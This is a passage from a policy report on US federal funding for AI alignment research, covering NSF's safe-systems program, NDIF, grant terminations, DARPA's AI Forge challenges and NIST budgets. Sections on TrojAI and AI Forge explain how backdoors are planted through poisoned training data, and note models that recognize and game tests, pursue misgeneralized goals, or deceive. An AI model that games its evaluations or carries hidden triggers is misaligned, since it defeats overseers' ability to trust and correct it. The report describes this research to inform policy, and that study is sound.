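Applicants had to explain in plain English what it would mean for their system to be safe, and define this precisely enough to test. They also had to list the conditions under which the system would be safe, provide a way to measure how well it met the definition, and show that the measurements were accurate. For example, a team designing a delivery robot might promise that the robot will hit a pedestrian less than once in a million miles, provided its cameras are clean. The team would then need a method for estimating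 the collision rate, and evidence from simulations and prototypes that the estimates are accurate. Applicants for the larger grants also had to plan experiments on a real system.

NSF made these demands because developers usually test a model on a fixed set of examples, which gives little evidence of how it will behave in unprecedented conditions. NSF recognized that it may be impossible to prove a system safe for every possible input, so it accepted evidence from test conditions that were realistic but "appropriately pessimistic".

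The program could fund a good deal of alignment research. NSF's examples of undesirable behavior included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair description of misalignment. NSF also expected that some projects would need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find problems that outside tests would miss. Research on how self-driving cars handle fog was eligible, but the program excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, such as hackers who deceive a car's cameras. Robustness against adversaries was the only kind of robustness that the Action Plan's research program later named.

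NSF (2023) announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, on October 31, 2023, the day after Biden signed EO 14110. The program predates the order, as applications had closed five months earlier, on May 26. The table lists the 11 funded projects.

| Universities | Subject |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike anything in a system's training |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and self-driving cars, and intervening when they act unsafely |
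| Virginia Tech; UC Berkeley | Keeping AI-run power systems safe during rare events |
| Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning with precise safety constraints |
| Harvard | Assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behavior |
| Illinois; South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes |
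| Pennsylvania; UC Berkeley | Balancing safety against learning in unknown environments |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Nebraska–Lincoln; Augusta | Safety assessments of autonomous systems |
| UCLA; Illinois | Safety checks and limits for AI that generates sequences |

Most of these projects concern robots, vehicles or other autonomous systems, and only those at Harvard and UCLA are mainly about generative AI. None of NSF's summaries mentions studying a model's internal workings. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls the safety of autonomous systems the catalyst for the program, which helps explain why most projects study them. The application rules may also have favored robots, because it is easier to list the conditions a robot will face than everything people might ask a chatbot.

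NSF did not extend the program beyond its two planned rounds. The second had a deadline of January 16, 2024 and a planned budget of $10 million, and NSF has since archived the program's page. One project funded with Open Philanthropy tests its methods on small self-driving vehicles. It continues until July 2027, according to the website Grant Engine, which republishes NSF award records.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

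In May 2024, NSF announced a much larger interpretability award, giving Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). David Bau, who leads NDIF, later recommended the same approach in his submission on the Action Plan.

Interpretability researchers often study models much weaker than the ones people use. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers in the field. Of those published since February 2023, 61 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25 percent. Explaining how such a model works may reveal little about abilities that appear only in larger models.

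Hardware is part of the problem. Each of a model's weights typically takes up two bytes of memory, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights, needs:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

A laboratory would need at least 11 high-end chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to load the model. Its researchers would also have to split the model across the chips and adapt their experiment to the split. NDIF spares them this work by keeping large models loaded on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois and letting many researchers use them at once.

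Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a simple experiment. A researcher asks a small version of Llama 3.1 to continue the phrase "The truth is the". The researcher's code sets the activity of three of the model's artificial neurons to a high value, and the model answers "lie" instead of "truth", so these neurons can reverse the meaning of what it writes. An ordinary chatbot service would not allow this experiment, because its users see only the model's answers.

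The researcher writes the code with NDIF's software, NNsight, and can first try it on a small model on a laptop. The researcher then changes one setting to send the experiment to the supercomputer in Illinois. NNsight converts the code into a list of operations, each tied to a point in the model's calculations, and the supercomputer carries them out as the model runs. It returns only the values the researcher asked to save. An experiment may take less than a second, so many people can share one copy of a model.

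NDIF's computers are free for academic users who have a US affiliation or an American collaborator, and anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware. People who do not write code can run experiments in a web browser, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

NDIF lists 32 papers by researchers who used its tools, many of them at leading AI conferences. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims users at more than 100 universities and laboratories, and over 1,000 citations. These are the project's own counts, and some of the researchers might have done their work without NDIF. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart that received technical advice from Bau's team.

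NDIF's main limitation is that it can offer only models whose weights are public. The largest it features, Llama 3.1 405B, was released in 2024 and is far behind the current leaders. If a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic behaves differently when it detects a test, outside researchers cannot use NDIF to find out why. For them to do so, the companies would have to host similar software themselves, as Bau and colleagues proposed.

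NSF pays for NDIF in installments. HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that the award runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and that NSF had raised its commitment from $1.6 million to $6.2 million by August 2025. This left about $2.8 million of the announced total for later years.

The NDIF award came six months after EO 14110, so it is harder to separate from the order by date. NSF's program director for NDIF said at the time that it "aligns with the goals" of the order. But the order did not assign NSF a task of this kind, and HigherGov's record describes the award as part of NSF's statutory mission. The project also kept its funding after Trump revoked the order. Biden's policy may still have made NDIF easier to justify inside the government.

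### Grant terminations

In April 2025, NSF began terminating grants that did not fit its new priorities. According to NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025), these included grants for research on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation, but AI remained a priority. Researchers could not appeal to the agency. By May 21, NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, almost half of them in STEM education, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*.

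Grant terminations affected computing less than education. Grant Witness, a project that tracks terminated federal grants, counts 85 in computing in its *NSF Summary*, about 8 percent of the total. AI-related grants were not exempt. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant on AI literacy that she told Miller and Zimmer (2025) she had considered "totally safe".

Alignment researchers were probably at greater risk from actions against whole universities:

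- **Harvard:** NSF terminated nearly 200 grants in spring 2025, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Harvard had one of the 11 safety projects.
- **UCLA:** The administration suspended 280 grants that summer, 65 of them in computing, as Shan (2025), in *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value*, reported. UCLA had a safety project with the University of Illinois.
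- **UC Berkeley:** NSF suspended 18 grants in April 2026, alleging that researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none, according to Grant Witness (2026). Berkeley was a partner in two safety projects.

It is unclear whether any of the safety projects lost its grant. Harvard's probably did, at least for a time, because the government was terminating the university's grants regardless of subject. Physics Today (2025) reports that courts and settlements later reinstated some grants at various universities. There is no sign that officials targeted AI safety, but working on a priority subject did not protect researchers at a university in dispute with the administration. A standard grant did not protect them either, because NSF can cut off unspent money even when it has committed the full amount at the start.

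### Fewer new awards

Congress rejected the President's proposed cut, and NSF's fiscal 2026 budget was only about 3 percent below its fiscal 2024 budget. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) credits the appropriations committees with consistently defending NSF while its standing in the executive branch collapsed.

Congress had less success in controlling how NSF divided the money. The main research account was the same size as in fiscal 2024, but Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates from NSF's spending plan that its six traditional research directorates would get $860 million less, a cut of 16 percent. Congress had said that none should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but the plan cut all six by more than that. One of them, the computing directorate, funded both NDIF and the program on safe systems, so any successor to those projects would have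 to compete for a smaller budget.

Widder has spent a career advocating for NSF and is not neutral, but the figures come from the agency. The only directorate to gain was technology and partnerships, which supports small businesses and the commercial use of research. NSF staff suspected that some of the money was for the agency's X-Labs initiative, which offers teams contracts worth $10 million to $50 million a year. One X-Labs team could therefore receive as much in a year as NSF had planned to spend on all its safe-systems projects combined.

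NSF was also slow to award the money it had. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF had made 6,200 awards in the fiscal year by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. Quinn also reported that NSF would not have to return unspent funds to the Treasury that year, so the money might reach researchers later. But a team that cannot pay its graduate students in the meantime may have to drop its project.

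At a hearing in July, members of the House Science Committee had asked Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that he said he did not know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. By the end of the fiscal year, the amount had grown to $1.4 billion, about a fifth of the main research budget. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes this figure from The New York Times.

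### Political appointees and peer review

The hearing also covered a proposed OMB rule that would let political appointees choose which research proposals receive federal funding. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, opposed it. Kratsios argued that fewer researchers were proposing groundbreaking or unconventional ideas, and said that NSF would continue to make awards on merit.

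His complaint has some basis, because expert panels can easily favor proposals that resemble work they already respect. Interpretability was once an unconventional subject, and an appointee who cared about it could fund it faster than a panel would. But NSF's reviewers only advise, and the agency's staff can already choose a riskier project if they see its promise. The rule would give the final choice to people who may know less about the science and who change with each administration. Alignment researchers have a particular reason to worry, since their field's vocabulary has become political. The term "AI safety" had already disappeared from the NIST institute's research agreement with its partners in 2025.

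### New money for interpretability

NSF did not announce an interpretability program of its own when the Action Plan came out. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* promised four initiatives: new AI research institutes, language models for science, testbeds, and the next phase of the National AI Research Resource. Safety researchers could use the last two, but the statement did not reserve a share of either for them.

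In September 2026, Stone, by then acting director, confirmed that NSF would follow the White House's research priorities for fiscal 2028, which treat AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. NSF will also contribute to a $5 billion federal pledge for that purpose. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, questioned whether Stone and Kratsios had the authority to make such changes without Congress. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026) describes the plan as taking money from programs Congress had approved.

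For university researchers who want to study how models work, NSF's main new offering is its part in AI Forge, which DARPA leads.

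## Defense research and the AI Forge program

DARPA had been funding research on explainable AI for eight years when the Action Plan recommended that it lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness. The resulting program, AI Forge, covers much more of the alignment field than the plan's single paragraph on the subject. Its agenda includes models that pursue the wrong goals, models that recognize when they are being tested, and systems whose work no human expert can check. By early December 2026, its sponsors had set out two rounds of research challenges but had not announced any awards.

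### Earlier defense and intelligence programs

DARPA's Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Its researchers built systems that explained their decisions, and studied whether the explanations helped people judge when to rely on a system. A convincing explanation may not give the real cause of a decision, a problem DARPA returned to in AI Forge.

DARPA also worked on defenses against deliberate attacks. In 2019 it invited proposals for *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, a program on inputs designed to fool a model, such as a sticker that makes a vision system mistake a tank for a truck. Defenses are hard to compare if each team chooses the attacks it tests against, so GARD's researchers built shared tools. Cooper (2024), in *DARPA Initiative Open Sources Tools Repository for AI Adversarial Defenses Evaluation*, reported that the public could now use their virtual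 testbed, toolbox, benchmark dataset and training materials. The testbed, Armory, lets researchers repeat the same evaluation with different defenses, according to *Every DARPA AI Program You Can Apply To in 2026*, a guide from Granted AI, a company that helps researchers find grants. GARD ended in early 2024.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started a program called TrojAI in 2019 to detect backdoors, or hidden triggers, in models. Suppose a contractor trains a model to read road signs, and an attacker adds pictures to the training data that show stop signs with a yellow square on them, labeled as speed limit signs. The model still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes its tests. Anyone who sticks a yellow square on a stop sign can then make a vehicle that uses the model drive through it. TrojAI's research teams wrote software that examined models, some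 with triggers and some without, and estimated the chance that each had one. NIST tested the software. Alignment researchers face a similar problem in detecting rare bad behavior that arises in training without an attacker.

On March 12, 2025, DARPA invited proposals for *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. DARPA wants a red team with the skills and tools to test autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the military could start using within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. SABER did not depend on EO 14110, which Trump had revoked seven weeks earlier, or on the Action Plan, which he published four months later.

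Another DARPA program, CLARA, approaches explanation differently. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, it combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives each conclusion from explicit rules. A person can check those steps one at a time, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

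The public budget figures mostly cover DARPA's AI work as a whole. DARPA says in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* that it has invested more than $2 billion since 2018 through its AI Next campaign. Granted AI counts roughly 50 programs in that campaign and reports that the fiscal 2025 budget request included $310 million for its successor, AI Forward, which focuses on trustworthiness. Congress has sometimes added money too, including $25 million for DARPA's AI research in fiscal 2019, according to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019). None of these figures separates spending on robustness or interpretability from spending on other AI work, such as translating intercepted messages.

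### The workshop and the 15 challenges

AI Forge began to take shape at a workshop in January 2026, six months after the Action Plan. DARPA and NSF describe the workshop in *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, a report they published that June with guidance from the NIST institute. The participants were eight frontier AI companies (developers of the most capable models), the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on a list of problems for universities to solve. The organizers mention no universities among the participants, so the people who would do the research apparently had little say in choosing it.

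The report contains five challenges in each of the three areas that the Action Plan had named. In plain terms, they are:

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behavior and use them to predict it | Build models that follow their operator's intent and ask for help when unsure | Withstand poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that develop over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where every part of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who adapt, including AI systems |
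| Automate explanations without making them misleading | Contain agents that may be untrustworthy | Keep groups of agents working when an enemy has taken over some of them |
| Explain the plans and actions of agents | Correct an agent while it is working | Protect systems that keep learning during use |
| Judge scientific results that exceed human expertise | Design tests that predict how an agent will perform in use | Measure robustness well enough to certify a system |

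The first interpretability challenge builds on experiments that trace a model's output to particular signals inside it, like the one with NDIF and Llama 3.1. Researchers do not yet know how to do this reliably for the largest models, or how the causes of an output change when a model is under stress or partway through a long task.

Suppose a model ranks satellite images for an analyst, and a researcher finds that it recognizes missile launchers partly by their shadows. The researcher can predict that the model will miss launchers on overcast days and check this with pictures taken under cloud. The challenge will have succeeded if operators can routinely make correct predictions of this kind about large models. A list of signals that tend to appear when a launcher is in the picture would not be enough, because some of them may not affect the ranking.

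DARPA and NSF also suggest using the same methods to extract new scientific concepts from models trained on scientific data. Bau and colleagues had made a similar case in their submission on the Action Plan.

The first control challenge is to build a model that continues to follow its operator's intent when circumstances change, detects the limits of its competence, and requests human guidance when the stakes are high. It is difficult to build these behaviors into the model itself, so that they do not depend on outside safeguards, and to provide evidence that they work.

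To succeed, the model would have to ask at the right times. If 50 of 1,000 tasks needed a human decision, a model that never asked would handle 95 percent of the tasks properly but get the 50 important ones wrong. Always asking would catch all 50 but interrupt the operator unnecessarily 950 times, and a busy operator might soon start approving everything without reading it. DARPA and NSF want a model that avoids both failures, including on tasks unlike those in its training.

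The first robustness challenge is data poisoning. DARPA and NSF think nobody can guarantee that the training data for large models is clean, because developers take so much of it from the internet. They also warn that an attacker may need only a small number of files to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the training set. If 300 files were enough, they would make up 0.03 percent of a million files but only 0.00003 percent of a billion, so they would be harder to find in the larger set.

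The open question is how to limit the influence of poisoned files that nobody has identified. One successful outcome would be a training method with a proven cap on how much any small group of files can change the model's behavior. Another would be a test that reveals a backdoor even if the poisoned files are never found. IARPA's TrojAI teams had already spent years working on such tests.

### Where the agenda matches alignment research

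Neither EO 14110 nor the Action Plan explicitly asked for research on models that evade human control. In *Critical AI Challenges for National Security*, however, DARPA and NSF trace many AI failures to two standard alignment problems, goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization. In goal misspecification, the training objective does not capture what people want. As an example of goal misgeneralization, a drone that trained only at bases where the landing pad was next to a tower may have learned to land next to towers. If so, it will fly skillfully to the wrong place at a base with a different layout.

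DARPA and NSF define misgeneralization as a learned capability that works in training but fails in a new situation, which is a looser definition than many alignment researchers use. It would cover a drone that simply crashed in unfamiliar weather. A project could therefore qualify by making a model more competent, even if the team learned nothing about the model's goals.

One of the control challenges uses "control" in the narrow sense of limiting the harm that could be done by an agent whose goals may have diverged from its operator's. This usage is unusual for a federal text. Another challenge includes tests for deception and for goals that change over time. A university could therefore apply to AI Forge with a project that treats the model itself as the adversary, without having to present the work as cybersecurity.

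DARPA and NSF also warn that capable agents can learn to recognize a test and "game" it, which resembles Dean Ball's concern about OpenAI's o3. The two agencies want tests that change too fast for models to learn and that disrupt a model's surroundings to see how it responds. Their report draws partly on conversations with the Action Plan's authors, which may be how some concerns missing from the plan's text reached the program.

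The last interpretability challenge is how to oversee AI systems that know more than their overseers. For example, a system might propose a new alloy and justify its strength with an argument that no materials scientist can follow. Laboratories can test the alloy, but testing may take years, and some scientific claims are even harder to check. DARPA and NSF suggest combining the judgments of experts and AI evaluators, then testing whether the evaluators are reliable. A researcher might plant errors in scientific papers and count how many an evaluator finds. A good score would be reassuring only if the planted errors resembled those a more capable system would make, and the overseers cannot be sure that they do.

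### Where military needs shape it

Much of the agenda would be unusual in a civilian program. DARPA and NSF want AI that works with old military equipment, meets strict certification rules and acts faster than people can supervise it. They also want to be able to correct an agent without interrupting its mission, and to stop an agent that handles both classified and unclassified files from leaking material between them. Meeting these engineering requirements would not show whether a model has the goals its developer intended.

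The challenge on continual learning shows most clearly how military needs can conflict with caution. Developers normally test a model with fixed weights and deploy that same model, but a system that keeps learning in the field changes after its last test. An enemy could also gradually feed it misleading data until it behaves badly. DARPA and NSF acknowledge these dangers but hold that the operational benefits outweigh them. A researcher without a mission to support might reasonably prefer not to deploy such systems until the problem is solved.

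In most of the program's control challenges, the model is supposed to follow the operator's intentions. This is sensible for a military system with a chain of command, but research on that basis will not help much when the operator's intentions are themselves dangerous.

### How universities compete for awards

DARPA and NSF publicly launched the program on June 1, 2026. The same day, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe their expertise and rank the three areas by interest. Each university had three weeks to send a single response, authorized by a senior official. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, which were not binding and were not yet part of a competition for funding.

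A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the program. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that operates the program's website, sets out the steps:

1. Riverside Research sends participating universities a call for proposals.
2. A university submits a five-page summary of its project, addressing one challenge.
3. A Governing Council reads the submissions and invites some teams to present at a Pitch Day.
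4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The team has 12 months to do the work and demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA has used pitch days before. At one event, its biological technologies office heard from 77 presenters and gave 42 of them awards of $100,000 to $300,000 each the same day. Twenty-nine of the 42 had never worked for DARPA. The format can evidently bring in newcomers quickly, though AI Forge's awards are larger and its teams must negotiate a contract after the pitch.

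Projects may cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, and DARPA expects to fund several a year. In the first cycle, Riverside Research capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead but not computing. DARPA wants universities to share their results, preferably under open-source licenses, so alignment researchers outside the program could use them too.

A university may submit only one proposal per cycle. The rule gives a small institution the same chance to apply as MIT or Berkeley. The list had 129 institutions in August. But expertise in a young field is unevenly spread, and a university with four strong interpretability groups has to choose one of them, although members of the others can join proposals led elsewhere. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. Foreign researchers without permanent residency can take part if they get approval before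 the pitch stage.

GovSignals lists 13 sponsors. Eleven are defense or intelligence organizations, including IARPA, which ran TrojAI. The other two are NSF and the NIST institute.

DARPA and NSF promise university teams access to the frontier companies' models and computing power. In the first cycle, applicants had to estimate how much computing or how many "model credits" they would need from cloud services. Such credits normally give access to a model's answers but not its internal signals. The answers are enough for the challenge on tracing failures from the outside, but a team that wants to find internal causes will probably have to study open-weight models, as NDIF's users do, unless a company agrees to give it more access.

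### The second cycle

DARPA and NSF revised the challenges every six months, as planned. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the second set, which has nine challenges in four areas. Interpretability went from five challenges to two, which are predicting failures early and establishing what caused them. Control has three and robustness has two. The other two are in a new area, AI assurance, which means evidence that a system works.

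The first assurance challenge is to verify scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise. This was listed under interpretability in the first cycle, but moving it to assurance makes sense because a person can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. The second challenge is to keep the case for trusting a system up to date. If a navigation model passes its tests in May, gets a software update in July and goes to the Arctic in November, its operators need to know how much of the May evidence still applies and which tests to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists had recommended assurance as a federal research priority before the Action Plan came out.

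The new control challenge on autonomous research and development is closer to the alignment field's central worries. It is meant to keep people in charge of AI systems that design and run experiments, possibly including experiments on AI. A research system with a slightly wrong goal could spend months producing results that serve that goal. If it also writes code or training data for other models, its mistakes could spread to them. In the first cycle, DARPA and NSF treated both dangers as examples within other challenges.

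This research may become useful to the government because the White House's budget guidance for fiscal 2028 favors AI-run laboratories. If agencies follow that guidance, they will fund autonomous research while AI Forge's teams work out how to control it.

### Awards and delay

Neither DARPA nor NSF had announced an AI Forge award or a total budget by early December 2026. GovSignals listed no active projects in late August. Granted AI listed August 24 as the deadline for first-cycle proposals, so the Governing Council may have chosen winners since then without naming them. The second cycle's timing was also unclear. In late November, the program's website still listed its schedule as due on October 23.

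The program's size can only be guessed from its rules. Six awards a year at the first cycle's cap would cost $9 million, plus computing. That is less than the $10.9 million in the first round of NSF's safe-systems program.

The agencies held the workshop about six months after the Action Plan was released and published the challenges after more than ten months. The first deadline for proposals came after 13 months. A team that signed its contract in December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, would finish in December 2027, about 29 months after the plan.

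Some of the delay is understandable, because three agencies had to agree on a program, find an administrator and persuade competing companies to cooperate. Congress also did not settle NSF's fiscal 2026 budget until January 2026. But before the plan came out, the Federation of American Scientists had warned that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts on AI security "perpetually behind the curve". AI Forge was meant to be fast, but its agenda changed before it announced any projects under the first version.

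The Genesis Mission moved much faster than AI Forge. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that 297 projects were selected in the mission's first year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the department could use its own laboratories and established ways of funding science, whereas AI Forge needed a new organization. Even so, an administration can evidently get AI research started quickly when it wants to.

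### Does industry neglect this research?

DARPA and NSF justify AI Forge by arguing that its challenges have no immediate commercial payoff, so industry leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". The argument is convincing for the most military parts of the agenda, because few commercial customers need an agent that can work across levels of secrecy or a group of drones that can keep operating after an enemy has taken over some of them.

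The argument is less convincing for the three research areas as a whole. The largest AI companies have their own interpretability teams. Any company that sells agents also has a reason to protect them from hijacking, and customers will pay more for an agent they don't have to watch. DARPA expects companies to be interested. It tells them that AI Forge will let them use "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent" on problems they share, and hopes they will later invest in the same research.

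A better case for public money is that companies are poorly placed to check their own products. A test that a university designed and published is more credible to a certifying official than one from the developer whose model is under review. By this argument, public funding for interpretability and testing would make sense even if companies were already spending heavily on them.

AI Forge's structure weakens this independence somewhat. The frontier companies helped choose the problems, and DARPA said it might share universities' responses with company representatives, once they joined the program, to get their advice on technical review. The companies will also provide models and expertise. Their involvement should keep the research relevant to current systems, but a team may hesitate to embarrass a company whose help it needs for its next project.

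### One-year projects

DARPA gave its Explainable AI program four years and GARD more than that, but AI Forge's projects last one year. The main argument for short projects is that the field moves quickly, so a four-year study of today's models could end up explaining systems that nobody uses. AI Forge's first cycle also offered as much money for a one-year project as NSF's safe-systems program had offered for its larger four-year projects. A professor could use that money to hire experienced engineers, which university grants rarely allow.

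A year is long enough for some of the challenges. A team with a working method could test it on a larger model, or build a benchmark for poisoned data that others then use. A year is probably too short for the control challenge on steerability, because researchers do not yet agree on what would count as proof. Doctoral students need several years of support and cannot build a thesis on a project that may end just as the first results arrive. The schedule therefore favors groups that already have staff, software and a partly developed idea.

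DARPA describes the projects as high-risk, so it expects some to fail, and a failed one-year project costs less than a failed four-year one. Successful projects face a larger problem, because the published process ends with the demonstration to the Governing Council and does not mention renewals. A team with promising results would presumably have to compete again, and by then its challenge might no longer be on the list.

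## How much money followed each policy

EO 14110 and the Action Plan led to little identifiable spending on alignment research. The clearest federal awards in the field, about $17 million from NSF, did not depend on either policy. The Action Plan has led to a research program, which had announced no awards by early December 2026, and to a request to more than double the NIST institute's budget. The full amount is unknown because the federal budget has no separate category for alignment research.

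### The funding lines

The table follows the main funding lines through the four stages. An agency may have paid for work marked "unknown" out of a larger budget, so "unknown" does not mean zero. The figures for NIST's AI work come from its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. NIST spends much of this money on its own staff, so its entry under "awarded" is the amount it legally committed, including salaries. Years are fiscal years, except for awards by agencies other than NIST.

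| Funding line | Directed | Requested | Appropriated | Awarded | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI work, including the institute | Partly, by both policies | $73.0M for 2027 | $51.0M for 2025, $56.0M for 2026 | $38.2M in 2025 | Independent |
| The NIST institute | By the Commerce Department, with later tasks from the Action Plan | $27M for 2027 | Up to $10M for 2024, up to $10M for 2026 | Unknown | Independent, but the 2027 request cites the Action Plan |
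| Technology Modernization Fund money for the institute | No | Unknown | Unknown | $10M in 2024 | Not the Action Plan; link to EO 14110 unclear |
| NSF's program on safe systems | No | Unknown | Unknown | $10.9M in the first round, second round unknown | Independent |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | No | Unknown | Unknown | $6.2M of a planned $9M by August 2025 | Independent |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | By EO 14110 | $30M for 2025 | $30M for 2026 | Unknown | EO 14110 |
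| Energy Department model tests and testbeds | By EO 14110 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly EO 14110 |
| Safety research at eight agencies | By the 2024 memorandum | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | EO 14110, indirectly |
| DARPA's GARD and SABER, IARPA's TrojAI | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Independent |
| AI Forge | By the Action Plan, as a recommendation | Unknown | Unknown | None announced by early December 2026 | Action Plan |

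The National AI Research Resource pilot received the largest sum clearly linked to EO 14110. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress provided $30 million for it in fiscal 2026, a year after Trump revoked the order. Biden had requested the same amount for fiscal 2025. But the pilot supports all kinds of AI research, and the share that goes to alignment is unknown.

The table shows no drop in funding after January 2025. NIST's AI appropriation rose by $5 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026, and the institute's ceiling stayed at its fiscal 2024 level. But both NSF lines pay for projects that the agency chose under Biden, and AI Forge had not named any teams. The Action Plan had therefore changed what alignment researchers at universities could apply for, but there was no public evidence that any of them had received money under it.

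### The request to expand the institute

The institute's $10 million is only about half a percent of NIST's total budget, but it is a larger share of the agency's AI funding:

$10 million ÷ $55 million for NIST's AI work ≈ 18 percent

This share is a maximum because the $10 million is a ceiling and the $55 million is a floor. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reported the $55 million as a ceiling too, but a ceiling would have let NIST spend less on AI than Congress intended.

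In January 2026, Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The President's request for fiscal 2027 would increase the institute's funding while cutting NIST's laboratory programs by about 14 percent. AI is the only program that would grow. NIST puts the institute's existing base at $11 million and asks for another $16 million. In slides shown to its advisers in June, NIST gave the new total as $28 million instead of $27 million, probably because it counted an inflation adjustment of about $1 million as part of the increase.

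Little of the new money would go to interpretability or control. Of the $16 million, $11 million is for rapid tests of American and foreign models, covering their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million is for researching and publishing evaluations of leading models, and for promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". NIST would add 34 positions, including two for specialists in offensive cyber work. Some of the new AI research scientists might study how models work, though the request does not call for this.

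NIST would measure the expansion's success by the number of test reports it publishes. Its target for fiscal 2027 is eight reports if Congress provides the increase and four if it does not. This measure rewards testing more models rather than learning more about each one. The target is also hard to reconcile with the White House's reported instruction in June to pause such reports.

As of June, the House's version of the fiscal 2027 budget would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the President requested. NIST's summary does not show how much of that would go to the institute.

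### A published estimate of what the institute needs

IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, has estimated the cost of everything the Action Plan and the Commerce Department asked the institute to do. It puts the institute's current budget at about $15 million a year, which is the annual ceiling plus half of the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST's accounts roughly support this figure, showing $4.3 million received in fiscal 2025 from the agency that houses the fund. The fund's money was temporary, and IFP describes it as a loan.

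For its estimate, IFP sorted the institute's tasks into four groups and worked out how many people each would need. It assumed a salary of $195,200 for each person and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000. The four groups cost:

- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government;
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards;
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the evaluations;
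- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and foreign partners.

These add up to $52 million. Managers and support staff, computing, outside contractors and other overhead bring the total to $84 million. IFP also priced a minimal version of the institute at $26 million, close to the President's request.

IFP estimates that an institute with $26 million could run basic tests but could not afford to collaborate with DARPA on interpretability, control and robustness, while one with $84 million could contribute a small team to that work. If so, the institute would be unable to do its part in AI Forge even if Congress granted the President's whole request.

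The estimate depends heavily on the number of staff. IFP consulted evaluation organizations and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies, including the British institute. The method is sensible but assumes those bodies are the right size. IFP also applied one salary to everyone, which it acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. IFP favors a larger institute, so a skeptical budget official would want to check the staffing figures first.

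### Why there is no single total

The government's main count of AI research spending comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. NITRD divides the spending into "core AI", meaning projects mainly about AI, and "AI crosscut", meaning the AI portion of projects mainly about something else, such as robotics. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) mentions interpretability, controllability and steerability alongside defenses against cyberattacks in one of six areas of AI research, but gives no dollar figure for any of the six.

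Official counts can differ even on whether spending is rising. According to NSF, its AI funding was $636 million in fiscal 2024 and would rise to $655 million under the President's request for fiscal 2026. By NITRD's count, NSF's core AI funding would fall from $550 million to $412 million over the same period, and the total including the crosscut portion would fall from $825 million to $517 million.

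SCSP (2024), a think tank focused on technological competition, complained that difficulty tracking federal research money makes planning harder, particularly for individual programs. Alignment research is even harder to track because it often makes up only part of a program. Anyone calculating a total must decide which projects to include, and that decision affects the total more than any budget change since 2023.

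The next table shows how much the total depends on what is counted. It spreads each NSF award evenly over four years, including the full $9 million for NDIF, and uses NIST's and DARPA's figures for fiscal 2025. The percentages are relative to the $4.2 billion that NITRD reports for all federal AI research that year.

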